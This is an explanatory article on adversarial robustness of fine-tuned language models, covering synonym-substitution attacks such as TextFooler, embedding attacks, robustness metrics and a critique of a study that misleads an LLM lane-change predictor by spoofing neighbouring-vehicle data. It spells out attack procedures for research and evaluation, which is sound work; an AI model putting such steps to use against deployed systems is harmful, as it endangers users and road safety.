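# Accuracy and adversarial robustness in fine-tuned language models, and the effect of stopping fine-tuning early

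## What accuracy, robustness and early stopping mean for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained language model on data for one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It usually makes the model much more accurate on that task. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input to cause an error. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Early stopping means ending training before the training loss has stopped falling, or going back to a version of the model saved before that point. It has long been used to keep models from fitting their training data too closely. A newer idea is that it might also make a fine-tuned model more robust to adversarial examples. Wang and Liu (2025) suggested this for a model that predicts lane changes,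 in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*.

This section concerns models whose answers are right or wrong. A chatbot's refusal of harmful requests is a different property. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) classifies it as adherence to intended behaviour, separately from stability under small changes of input.

### From a general model to a specialised predictor

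One sentence in a standard set of film reviews reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A pre-trained model can predict missing or following words in this sentence, but it has no output that means "negative review". The usual way to give it one is to add a small extra layer, called a classification head. The model turns each word into a list of numbers (a word embedding), passes these through its layers, and produces one list of numbers that summarises the sentence. The head converts that summary into a probability for each label, say 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for positive. Another way is to put the question in a prompt and train the model to write the label as its answer. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compared both methods on patent documents.

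Training then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. The loss can keep falling long after the answers have stopped changing. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that example from about 0.105 to 0.010, but the prediction is "negative" both times. Much of late fine-tuning consists of changes like this one, which raises the question of what it does to a model besides improving its accuracy.

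Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition beside them. A layer that originally multiplied by a matrix $W$ now multiplies by $W + cBA$, where $c$ is a fixed scaling constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a square $W$ with 1,024 rows, full fine-tuning trains about a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains $2 \times 1{,}024 \times 16$, or roughly 33,000. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained 12.2 million of the 3.2 billion parameters in one of their patent classifiers, and it scored about as well as PatentBERT, a smaller model with all 346 million of its parameters trained.

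The accuracy gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning was 2–3 percentage points more accurate at conventional learning rates. For one of their two model types, they then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the gap closed. So a difference in robustness between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one could also come from the learning rate or from how long each was trained.

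### How an attacker changes the words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack on text classifiers. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it texts and read the probabilities it returns. The steps below show the attack on the review above, with invented probabilities.

1. Delete each word in turn and note how far the probability of the right label falls. If deleting "contrived" takes "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, that word scores 0.25; if deleting "characters" takes it to 0.94, that word scores 0.01. Rank the words by score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
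2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and that leave the meaning of the sentence close to the original, as a separate language model measures it.
3. Try each survivor in the sentence. If any of them flips the label, take the one closest in meaning and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the probability of the right label most ("engineered", say, at 0.74) and go on to the next word.

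In this review, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The altered sentence is as negative as the original, but the classifier, an older recurrent network, changed its label to positive.

BERT, a pre-trained model that Google released in 2018, was not much more robust. After fine-tuning on the same reviews, it got 86.0% of test items right, but only 11.5% after Jin and colleagues attacked them by changing about one word in six. The ranking step accounts for most of the drop, since BERT still got 68.3% right when they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random.

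*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept this scheme but ranked each word by masking it instead of deleting it, and used a second copy of BERT to propose substitutes that suit the context. On long IMDB film reviews, this attack reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and needed fewer than half as many queries. A robustness figure therefore applies only to a particular attack and attack budget, meaning the limits on the attacker, such as how many words may change and how many queries are allowed.

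Surviving an attack of this kind does not prove that a text would withstand every combination of synonyms, because the search is greedy and fixes one word before moving to the next. With 50 alternatives for each of ten words, there are about $10^{17}$ possible sentences, and the attacker tries a few hundred. *S-GBT* (2026) uses a much stricter standard, certified robustness, which counts a text as robust only if no permitted combination of synonyms changes the label.

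### Attacks on the embeddings

An attacker who can see inside the model has a more direct route. The gradient of the model's output with respect to the word embeddings gives the direction in which a small shift of those numbers hurts most. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used a single step,

$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s),$$

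where $s$ stands for the embeddings of the whole text, $y$ for the right label and $\epsilon$ for the permitted size of the shift. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient after each one, and whenever the total shift exceeds the limit it pulls the result back to the boundary. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran it with five steps, a step size of 0.03 and a maximum norm of 1.

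This attack is realistic on images, where a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel, but not on text, because nobody could type in an embedding that, in the words of Miyato and colleagues, "does not map to any word". They offered their method only as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Gradient attacks on embeddings remain useful because they take little enough computation to run inside a training loop. But a model that withstands them may still fail against synonyms, and Wang and Lin mention the mismatch between shifted embeddings and real adversarial text as a common explanation for the limited success of defences built on these attacks.

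### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set has 100 reviews, and a fine-tuned model labels 92 of them correctly. An attacker then alters those 92 reviews, and the model mislabels 69 of them. It still labels the other 23 correctly.

- Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered items that the model gets right, is 92%.
- Accuracy under attack, the share of all items still right afterwards, is 23%.
- Attack success rate, the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors, is 69/92, or 75%.

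The eight reviews that the model had wrong from the start count against it in accuracy under attack but are excluded from the attack success rate. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) state this exclusion explicitly in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, and papers that don't can be hard to compare. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − attack success rate), so readers can check published tables by calculating any one of the three numbers from the other two. For one undefended model, Wang and Lin report 93.36% clean accuracy and 6.59% accuracy under attack, which implies an attack success rate of 92.94%, the same figure they report.

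The choice of measure can decide which of two models looks more robust. Add an earlier checkpoint (a saved state) of the same invented model, which gets only 80 of the reviews right and keeps 22 of them under attack:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy under attack | 22% | 23% |
| Attack success rate | 72.5% | 75% |

The earlier checkpoint is more robust when measured by attack success rate, but its accuracy under attack is slightly lower, and it makes 12 more errors without an attack. Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy has the same weakness as using attack success rate, because a model that starts with lower accuracy tends to lose less. Accuracy under attack is usually the safer measure for choosing which checkpoint to deploy.

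### Three claims that share the name "trade-off"

Papers on this subject speak of "the" trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some studies compare different models and find that the more accurate ones are easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported this pattern across 18 image classifiers. Text models don't follow it reliably. Jin and colleagues found that BERT was both more accurate and harder to mislead than the older networks they tested. Alajmi and colleagues fine-tuned five Arabic models to judge the sentiment of tweets, and the most accurate, MARBERT at 99%, was also the most robust overall. But when the attacker paraphrased whole sentences, MARBERT's accuracy fell to 14%, while the least accurate of the five kept 28%. The models in such comparisons also differ in architecture and training text, so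 the comparisons can't isolate the effect of accuracy on robustness.

A separate claim is that a single model becomes less robust as fine-tuning continues, with its architecture and data held fixed. If accuracy levels off while robustness keeps falling, stopping at the right moment preserves some robustness and loses little accuracy, but if the two rise together, stopping early lowers both. The comparison between models doesn't settle which of these happens, because a large model could be more robust than a small one at every stage and still become less robust with each epoch (one pass through the training data).

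Adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered, can reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a model must lose some clean accuracy to become robust, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes this loss as common. In language models it is often small. Alajmi and colleagues put it at roughly 1–2%, and in one of Wang and Lin's tests, PGD training raised BERT's clean accuracy by about a point. These results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacks, reduces robustness. Early stopping is also used in adversarial training, but to limit a different problem, robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), a study of image models, found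 that almost no other remedy for it worked better.

### How early stopping works in practice

The developer splits the labelled data into training, validation and test sets. During training on the first set, the developer saves a checkpoint at intervals, perhaps once an epoch, and scores it on the validation set. When the score has not improved for a set number of checks, the developer stops training and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The developer does not use the test set until then. A simpler variant fixes the number of training steps in advance, as Wang and Liu did with their two stopping points. Stopping at a fixed step can show that an earlier model behaved differently, but it gives no rule for when to stop on another task.

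The score used to decide when to stop is nearly always validation loss or validation accuracy, measured on clean (unperturbed) data. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because a model can grow more confident in its few mistakes without changing any answer. For fine-tuned language models, clean accuracy may not indicate when to stop. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) describes a BERT model, trained on a small dataset, whose held-out accuracy was comparable after 5 epochs and after 25. That accuracy gave no particular reason to stop at either point, and it could not have shown whether robustness changed between them.

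Using accuracy under attack to decide when to stop means attacking the validation set afresh at every checkpoint. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so one check on 1,000 reviews would take over a million runs of the model, compared with a thousand for a check of clean accuracy. Reusing one set of adversarial examples would take far less computation, but the examples are tailored to the model that the attacker queried. BERT still classified 90.2% of IMDB reviews correctly after Jin and colleagues had altered them to defeat a convolutional network. Two checkpoints of one model have much more in common than those two networks do, so reused examples would presumably lose less of their effect, but they would still tend to make later checkpoints look more robust than they are. Tracking the loss on shifted embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did alongside the clean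 loss, also takes far less computation, but it resembles a real attack less closely.

Choosing a checkpoint by robustness alone may yield one that is too inaccurate to use, so it makes sense to consider accuracy as well. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), which studies image models that recognise places, plots every epoch by its robustness and its loss of clean accuracy, then selects the most robust checkpoint whose loss is within a set limit. With a limit of five points, the paper's own method yielded a model that scored 47.3% under attack. Plain adversarial training produced no checkpoint within that limit, although its best one reached 56.1% with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Checkpoints that no other beats on both scores form a Pareto frontier, and the limit determines which of them is selected.

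The data used to choose a checkpoint should not also be used to report its results, whatever the selection rule. Alderete and colleagues give an example from research on LoRA and similar methods. Early papers used one dataset for both purposes and found that these methods matched full fine-tuning. With a separate set for selection, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on the larger tasks. The same caution applies to the attack. A checkpoint chosen because it withstood TextFooler will look good against TextFooler, so a fair test needs a different attack as well as fresh data.

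## The lane-change study that proposed stopping early

In November 2025, Wang and Liu posted a study of how easily an attacker can mislead a language model that predicts what a car on a motorway will do next. Early stopping comes up in a side comparison. They attacked a model fine-tuned for 7,000 iterations and a version stopped at 4,500, and the earlier version's performance fell less. This comparison is the study's only evidence for stopping early, and its strength depends heavily on exactly how the two models differed.

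### The predictor

Wang and Liu built on LC-LLM, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) presented as the first large language model for lane-change prediction. LC-LLM is a model from Meta's Llama 2 family, fine-tuned to take a description of a traffic scene in words and numbers and predict in text what happens next. The scenes come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes.

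Each prompt opens with fixed instructions on the model's role, the coordinates and the form of the answer, followed by a description of the scene. In one of Wang and Liu's examples, the target car (the one whose movement the model has to predict) is in the rightmost lane, moving forward at 78.52 km/h and sideways at 2.05 km/h. The prompt also lists the target car's acceleration, size and positions over the past two seconds, and describes two neighbouring cars, one ahead on the left, 103 m away at 85.43 km/h, and one behind on the left, 60 m away at 91.84 km/h. The model outputs a code for the intention (0 for keeping the lane, 1 for a left change, 2 for a right change) and a position for each of the next four seconds. For this scene, it predicted a left change that would put the car 89.56 m further forward and 1.61 m to the left after four seconds.

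Wang and Liu fine-tuned their main model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using LoRA at rank 64 on 100,000 samples balanced across lane keeping, left changes and right changes. They tested it on 1,000 random validation samples and call the results preliminary. Peng and colleagues had used 24,000 test samples and averaged over five repeats.

### An attack that changes one number

The attacker may change one number in the prompt by at most 10%, and that number must describe a neighbouring vehicle. Data about neighbours arrive through radar, lidar or radio messages that someone could spoof, whereas the target car's own data come from internal sensors that an outsider can't easily reach. In the example above, the attacker could report the speed of the car ahead on the left as anything from 76.9 to 94.0 km/h, or its distance as anything from 92.7 to 113.3 m.

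To find a damaging change, Wang and Liu used differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients:

1. Draw five candidates at random. Each consists of a feature (a neighbour's position, speed or acceleration) and a change to it.
2. For each candidate, build a rival out of three others, $v = x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3)$. Each component of the rival comes from $v$ with probability 0.9, and otherwise from the old candidate.
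3. Put the rival's number into the prompt, run the model and measure the prediction loss. Keep the rival only if the loss is higher than the old candidate's.
4. Repeat for at most ten rounds.

This makes about 55 runs of the model per test sample, which is a small search. The method comes from image research, where Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, kept 400 candidates for up to 100 rounds to change one pixel of a picture. A traffic prompt has far fewer numbers than a picture has pixels, so the comparison makes the search look weaker than it is. Still, as with the synonym attacks, a longer search might succeed where this one fails.

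The attacker may be too strong in one respect. Wang and Liu assume that the attacker sees only prompts and outputs, but calculating a prediction loss also requires a correct answer. If they used the car's true path, as the term suggests, their attacker had information that would not be available in real driving until four seconds later.

### The results

Wang and Liu scored the intention with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of cars given a label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of cars belonging to a label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean,

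$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On unaltered prompts, the main model recognised every car that kept its lane (recall 100%), but only 81% of the cars it labelled as keeping their lane did so, which gives an F1 of 89. The main reported score is the average F1 across the three labels. With classes of roughly equal size, this average is similar to accuracy.

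For the positions, they used root mean square error (RMSE),

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true position and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one. Squaring makes a few large mistakes count for more than many small ones. The table gives the error at four seconds, averaged over the forward and sideways directions.

| Model | F1, clean | F1, attacked | Position error, clean | Position error, attacked |
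|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, 7,000 iterations | 92 | 81 | 0.70 m | 0.90 m |
| 13B, 4,500 iterations | 90 | 84 | 0.71 m | 0.75 m |
| 7B | 87 | 80 | 0.88 m | 0.89 m |
| 13B with chain-of-thought | 95 | 88 | 0.69 m | 0.77 m |

The 7B model is the smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. The chain-of-thought model learned to write brief reasoning before its answer. Wang and Liu concluded from the top two rows that regularisation such as early stopping "could be helpful" for the balance between accuracy and robustness. They also concluded that larger and more specialised models are likely to be more susceptible to attack.

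### The drop and the level

That conclusion about larger models is based on the size of the drop in F1, which was 11 points for the 13B model and 7 for the 7B model. But the 13B model still finished at 81 and the 7B model at 80, so someone expecting an attack would have no reason, based on F1, to prefer the smaller model. Wang and Liu themselves note that the 13B model falls to about the level of the 7B.

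A difference between two drops always splits into two parts. For models A and B,

$$\text{drop}_A - \text{drop}_B = (\text{clean}_A - \text{clean}_B) + (\text{attacked}_B - \text{attacked}_A).$$

Only the last bracket measures a gain for B under attack. The bracket before it measures how far B's accuracy was below A's without an attack. With the 13B model as A and the 7B model as B, the difference of 4 points is $5 + (-1)$, because the smaller model starts 5 points lower and ends 1 point lower. Position error looks slightly different. Under attack, the 7B model's error is 0.89 m, a centimetre better than the 13B model's 0.90 m, but it was already 0.88 m without an attack.

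The early-stopped model does better by this test, because its drop is 5 points smaller than the fully trained model's. Two of those points come from its lower score on clean data and three from its higher score under attack, where its position error is 0.75 m, compared with 0.90 m for the fully trained model. If the numbers hold, stopping early trades some performance on clean data for better performance under attack, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

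The chain-of-thought model has a higher F1 score than the early-stopped model both on clean data (95 versus 90) and under attack (88 versus 84). It gains robustness without giving up accuracy, which complicates the case for stopping early. The early-stopped model does better only on position error under attack, where its error is 2 cm lower. Chain-of-thought also requires more computation in training and in use. Wang and Liu did not try stopping a chain-of-thought model early, so their study doesn't show whether the two gains add up.

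Comparing score levels also shows that fine-tuning can't stop too early. Peng and colleagues tested a 7B Llama 2 chat model on the same kind of task, and its F1 was about 22 before fine-tuning and 88.6 after. A model that scores 22 on clean prompts can't be robust in any useful sense, so fine-tuning must at first steeply raise the score under attack. Wang and Liu's figures suggest that the score later peaks and declines, but two measurements aren't enough to locate the peak or to tell whether 84 and 81 are on opposite sides of it.

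### Which predictions went wrong

The average F1 hides a marked difference between kinds of error. This table shows recall for each type of manoeuvre.

| True behaviour | 7,000 iterations, clean | 7,000 iterations, attacked | 4,500 iterations, clean | 4,500 iterations, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lane | 100% | 76% | 100% | 94% |
| Changes left | 89% | 75% | 83% | 70% |
| Changes right | 89% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

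Nearly all of the early-stopped model's advantage comes from cars that stay in their lane. Under attack, the fully trained model wrongly predicts a lane change for 24% of these cars, compared with 6% for the early-stopped model. But the early-stopped model does worse on left changes, missing 30% of them under attack, compared with 25% for the fully trained model. A false alarm may cause needless braking, while a missed lane change can leave the system unprepared for a car that moves across. For someone who cares mainly about missed left changes, these results favor training longer.

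The position errors mostly repeat this finding. When Wang and Liu attacked the fully trained model, its sideways error at four seconds rose from 0.62 to 0.93 m, but its forward error rose only from 0.78 to 0.86 m. A model that wrongly expects a lane change will also place the car too far to one side. An extra sideways error of two metres on about 12% of the cars would account for the whole sideways rise. That share is close to the 11 points of F1 that the model lost, so both halves of the results table probably measure the same effect.

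Wang and Liu pooled predictions made at different times before the lane change, which probably matters. In the first version of *LC-LLM*, the 13B model had an F1 of 95.7 when the lane change was less than a second away and 81.3 when it was three to four seconds away. Peng and colleagues explain that a car has usually not begun to move sideways that early, so the model has to rely on the vehicles around it. The attacker is allowed to alter only the data about those vehicles, so the attack probably does most of its damage to these early predictions. A breakdown by lead time would show whether stopping fine-tuning early helps with them or only with easier cases.

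### How much of the difference could be noise

For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is about 1.2 points at 81% or 84% and about 0.9 points at 90% or 92%. These figures should also be close for F1, which is not exactly a proportion.

If the two models' errors were independent, the 3-point difference under attack would have a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to about 6. But the models answered the same questions, which usually makes the standard error smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) derives a rule of thumb from comparisons of many pairs of language models that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same items is about the same as that of one model alone. By that rule, the interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points,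 so the early-stopped model is probably better on this kind of data, but the gain could be too small to matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish such paired differences with their standard errors. For these two models, calculating the standard error would require only a count of the items that one got right and the other got wrong.

The difference between the drops, 11 points against 6, is harder to explain by the choice of test items. If the attack only turns correct answers into wrong ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 5 points is about four standard errors. But part of that gap comes from the lower starting point. The assumption about the attack also doesn't hold exactly, because the chain-of-thought model recognised 95% of lane changes to the right on clean prompts and 100% under attack.

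Position error is even noisier. As a control, Wang and Liu changed a random feature by a random amount within the same limit. This should make predictions slightly worse or leave them unchanged, and F1 did fall from 92 to 91. But the average position error improved from 0.70 to 0.66 m, and its forward component from 0.78 to 0.66 m. That 4 cm change in the average is as large as the attack's effect on the early-stopped model, whose error rose from 0.71 to 0.75 m. The fully trained model's rise of 20 cm is well beyond this, but small differences in the position columns, such as 0.75 against 0.77, are not worth interpreting.

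The attack's search also adds noise. Wang and Liu repeated the attack on the fully trained model with limits of 20% and 30%, and F1 fell from 81 to 74 and then 72. Any change allowed at 10% is also allowed at 20%, so a perfect search would do at least as much damage at the wider limit. Yet the sideways error was 0.89 m at 20%, lower than the 0.93 m at 10%. This could be because the search targets total loss, which can rise without every component getting worse. But an attack with five candidates will also miss some of the worst changes, and it may miss more of them in one model than in another. Wang and Liu did not report results at the wider limits for the early-stopped model, so its 3-point lead might grow or vanish there.

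### One seed and two stopping points

These calculations account only for the choice of test items, not for the possibility that training the same model again would give a different result. Wang and Liu fixed one random seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how typical its result is.

The effect of the random seed varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. By their formula, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a large set of question pairs and about 18 points on a small inference task. The lane-change model had 100,000 training samples, so its clean accuracy is probably fairly stable across seeds, but its behaviour on unusual inputs may be less so. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019),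 in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on one dataset and got clean accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object, the same models' accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Those sentences were a fixed challenge set, not an attack, and BERT is now an old model, but the results show that models with similar accuracy on clean data can differ greatly on other inputs. Refusal of harmful requests is a separate property that can also depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after otherwise identical fine-tuning.

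If the 4,500-iteration model is an earlier state of the same run, the two models share a seed, and luck in the initial weights affects both. Robustness could still fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, and a comparison of two isolated checkpoints would measure it at arbitrary moments. Wang counts the number of training steps among the sources of noise and gives an example in which averaging over five consecutive checkpoints roughly doubled the statistical strength of a comparison, from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging would work here too. If the models at 4,000, 4,500 and 5,000 iterations all scored about 84 under attack, and those at 6,500, 7,000 and 7,500 all scored about 81, the decline would be much more believable.

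### What an "iteration" was

The published settings don't show how many times 7,000 iterations go through the data, so they leave open whether the longer-trained model could have begun to memorise repeated examples. Wang and Liu list a batch size of 8, gradient accumulation over 8 steps (the program adds up the gradients of eight batches before it changes the weights), two epochs and two graphics processors. But an iteration could be a single batch or a full weight update, and the batch size could be per processor or in total.

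| One iteration means | Samples used | Passes through the data by 4,500 | Passes by 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 8 in total | 8 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| One batch of 8 on each processor | 16 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| One weight update, 8 samples per batch in total | 64 | 2.88 | 4.48 |
| One weight update, 8 samples per batch on each processor | 128 | 5.76 | 8.96 |

None of these readings gives the stated two epochs at 7,000 iterations, and the last two rows far exceed that number. Peng and colleagues list the same batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs for LC-LLM, which they trained on eight processors with 144,000 samples. Peng shared her code with Wang and Liu, who may therefore have kept its settings and stopped the program at a chosen iteration. If the top row is correct, neither model saw any sample twice.

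Even then the data would be quite repetitive. About two thirds of the 100,000 samples are lane changes, and highD has about 5,600 complete lane changes. If the samples came only from those, each manoeuvre supplied around a dozen samples, at slightly different moments and with nearly the same neighbouring vehicles. So a model could learn the details of particular scenes within one pass. But people who recommend early stopping usually have repeated epochs in mind, which is a different process, and advice based on learning from near-duplicates in one pass would not carry over to a task with a few thousand unrelated examples.

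Wang and Liu also leave the learning-rate schedule incomplete. They give a learning rate of 0.0005 and 600 warm-up steps, but do not say what happens to the rate after warm-up. Many training programs lower it steadily to zero by the last planned step. If they did this over a planned run of 7,000 iterations and saved the model at 4,500, the rate was still 39% of its peak, and the model had not yet received the small final updates. If they planned a separate run of 4,500 iterations, the rate had already reached zero. Their description of a variant made "by stopping the training process early" fits the single run better. In that case, the later model had both more training and a lower final learning rate, and either could have changed its robustness. If the rate was constant after warm-up, the two models did not differ in final learning rate.

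The 7,000-iteration model also probably hadn't been trained for too long by ordinary standards. Its clean F1 rose from 90 to 92 between 4,500 and 7,000 iterations. In a revised version of August 2024, Peng and colleagues report an F1 of 97.1 for LC-LLM, and *SAM-LLM* (2025), a later predictor of the same type, reaches 98.73% intention accuracy on highD. The test samples differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model had room to improve. A developer who watched validation accuracy would have kept training it. Stopping at 4,500 iterations therefore requires the developer to give up accuracy deliberately, which stopping at a plateau does not.

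### Over-reliance on exact values

Wang and Liu argue that the longer-trained model had become over-specialised, with such strong learned links between particular features and outcomes that it depended on the features' precise values. For example, a model that has learned that a car will pull out when the one ahead is slow is often right. But if it has also learned a sharp threshold for "slow", a change of a few km/h can reverse its answer. This explanation is close to the theory of non-robust features, which are patterns that help prediction but that a small change can reverse.

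As evidence, they recorded which feature the search chose for each test sample and how much damage the change did. Five features accounted for a disproportionate share of the damage. These were the speeds of the vehicles ahead, ahead on the left and ahead on the right, and the distances to the following vehicle and to the one ahead on the left. The damage was less concentrated in the chain-of-thought model, which they take as a sign that reasoning spreads the prediction over more features, so that a false value in one matters less.

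The analysis fits the explanation, but it compares models with and without chain-of-thought. Evaluating early stopping requires comparing the models at 4,500 and 7,000 iterations, and Wang and Liu did not publish a feature analysis of the 4,500-iteration model. If over-reliance grows during fine-tuning, the damage should be more spread out at 4,500 iterations than at 7,000. This would be simple to check with the records the attack already produces.

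The attack budget also favours features with large values, because it limits each change to 10% of the feature's value. An attacker can change a speed of 85 km/h by 8.5 km/h and a distance of 103 m by 10 m, but can hardly change an acceleration near zero. This might be part of the reason speeds and distances top the list.

Chain-of-thought may help because the reasoning relies on information that the attack can't change or often leaves true, which has little to do with spreading the risk. In Wang and Liu's example, the reasoning includes the target car's own sideways speed and acceleration and a statement that the space ahead on the left is free, and it ends with the prediction that the car will change to the left. The attacker isn't allowed to alter the target car's speed or acceleration, and "free" is a coarse description that often stays true when a distance changes by a tenth. An attack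 on the target car's own data would show how much of the chain-of-thought model's robustness comes from relying on such information.

The predictor is good partly because it relies on neighbouring vehicles. Peng and colleagues trained a version of LC-LLM that received only the target car's data. This attack could not affect that version, because its prompt contains no neighbouring vehicles. But adding the map, the surrounding vehicles and the chain-of-thought instructions raised F1 by 19%, which puts the restricted version at about 74. Wang and Liu's fully trained model still scored 81 after the attack. The two figures come from different models and test sets, but they illustrate that a predictor whose score does not drop under attack can still be the worse choice in every condition.

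### Since publication

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the stopping result or published a journal version with more runs. The closest later publication is a commentary by Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*. They write that larger models are not necessarily more robust, especially against attackers who optimise their changes for the deployed model, and they treat the relation between size and robustness as an open problem. They ran no experiments and do not discuss when to stop fine-tuning.

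Ordinary resources would be enough to test properly whether accuracy under attack peaks before clean accuracy does. Attacking 1,000 samples takes about 55,000 runs of the model, and Peng and colleagues report that their 13B model processes a batch of 32 in 26.72 seconds. At that speed, attacking one checkpoint takes about 13 hours. Testing ten checkpoints from each of three seeds would take about 16 days on one machine, in addition to the training time.

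## Why accuracy and robustness could conflict, and why stopping could help

Wang and Liu explained their result by saying that, with longer training, the model came to rely too heavily on the exact values of a few features. Theorists have worked on a general form of this idea since at least 2018, mostly with linear models and image classifiers. Early stopping can help in this way only if an accurate model must rely on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse, and if training picks up those patterns later than the more robust ones. There is decent evidence for the first condition on images. Whether the second holds depends on what the attacker is allowed to change and on the initial weights.

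### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off in an invented task simple enough to work through by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, and each of $d$ weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature matches only 95% of the time, so training for accuracy tends to favor the average.

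An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves a correct strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign, so a model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. If there are more weak features, a much smaller shift is enough. With 10,000 of them, a mean of 0.03 gives the same accuracy before the attack, and a shift of 0.06 lowers it to 0.13%.

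No cleverer combination of the features escapes this. On clean data, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features then usually point the other way. A model with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of them. The attack turns the weak features against the label on every input, so the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature now look just like those disagreements. The model sides with the weak features again, and is right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a model with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

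$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

so 96% clean accuracy allows up to 76% under attack.

The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least $2\eta$, the distance between the two classes. Under these assumptions, more training data can't remove the conflict.

### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether real data contain anything like the weak features. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

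$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. In the invented task, the attack lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.9 to 0.3, which is still positive, but it lowers each weak feature's correlation from 0.3 to −0.3, so the weak features are non-robust.

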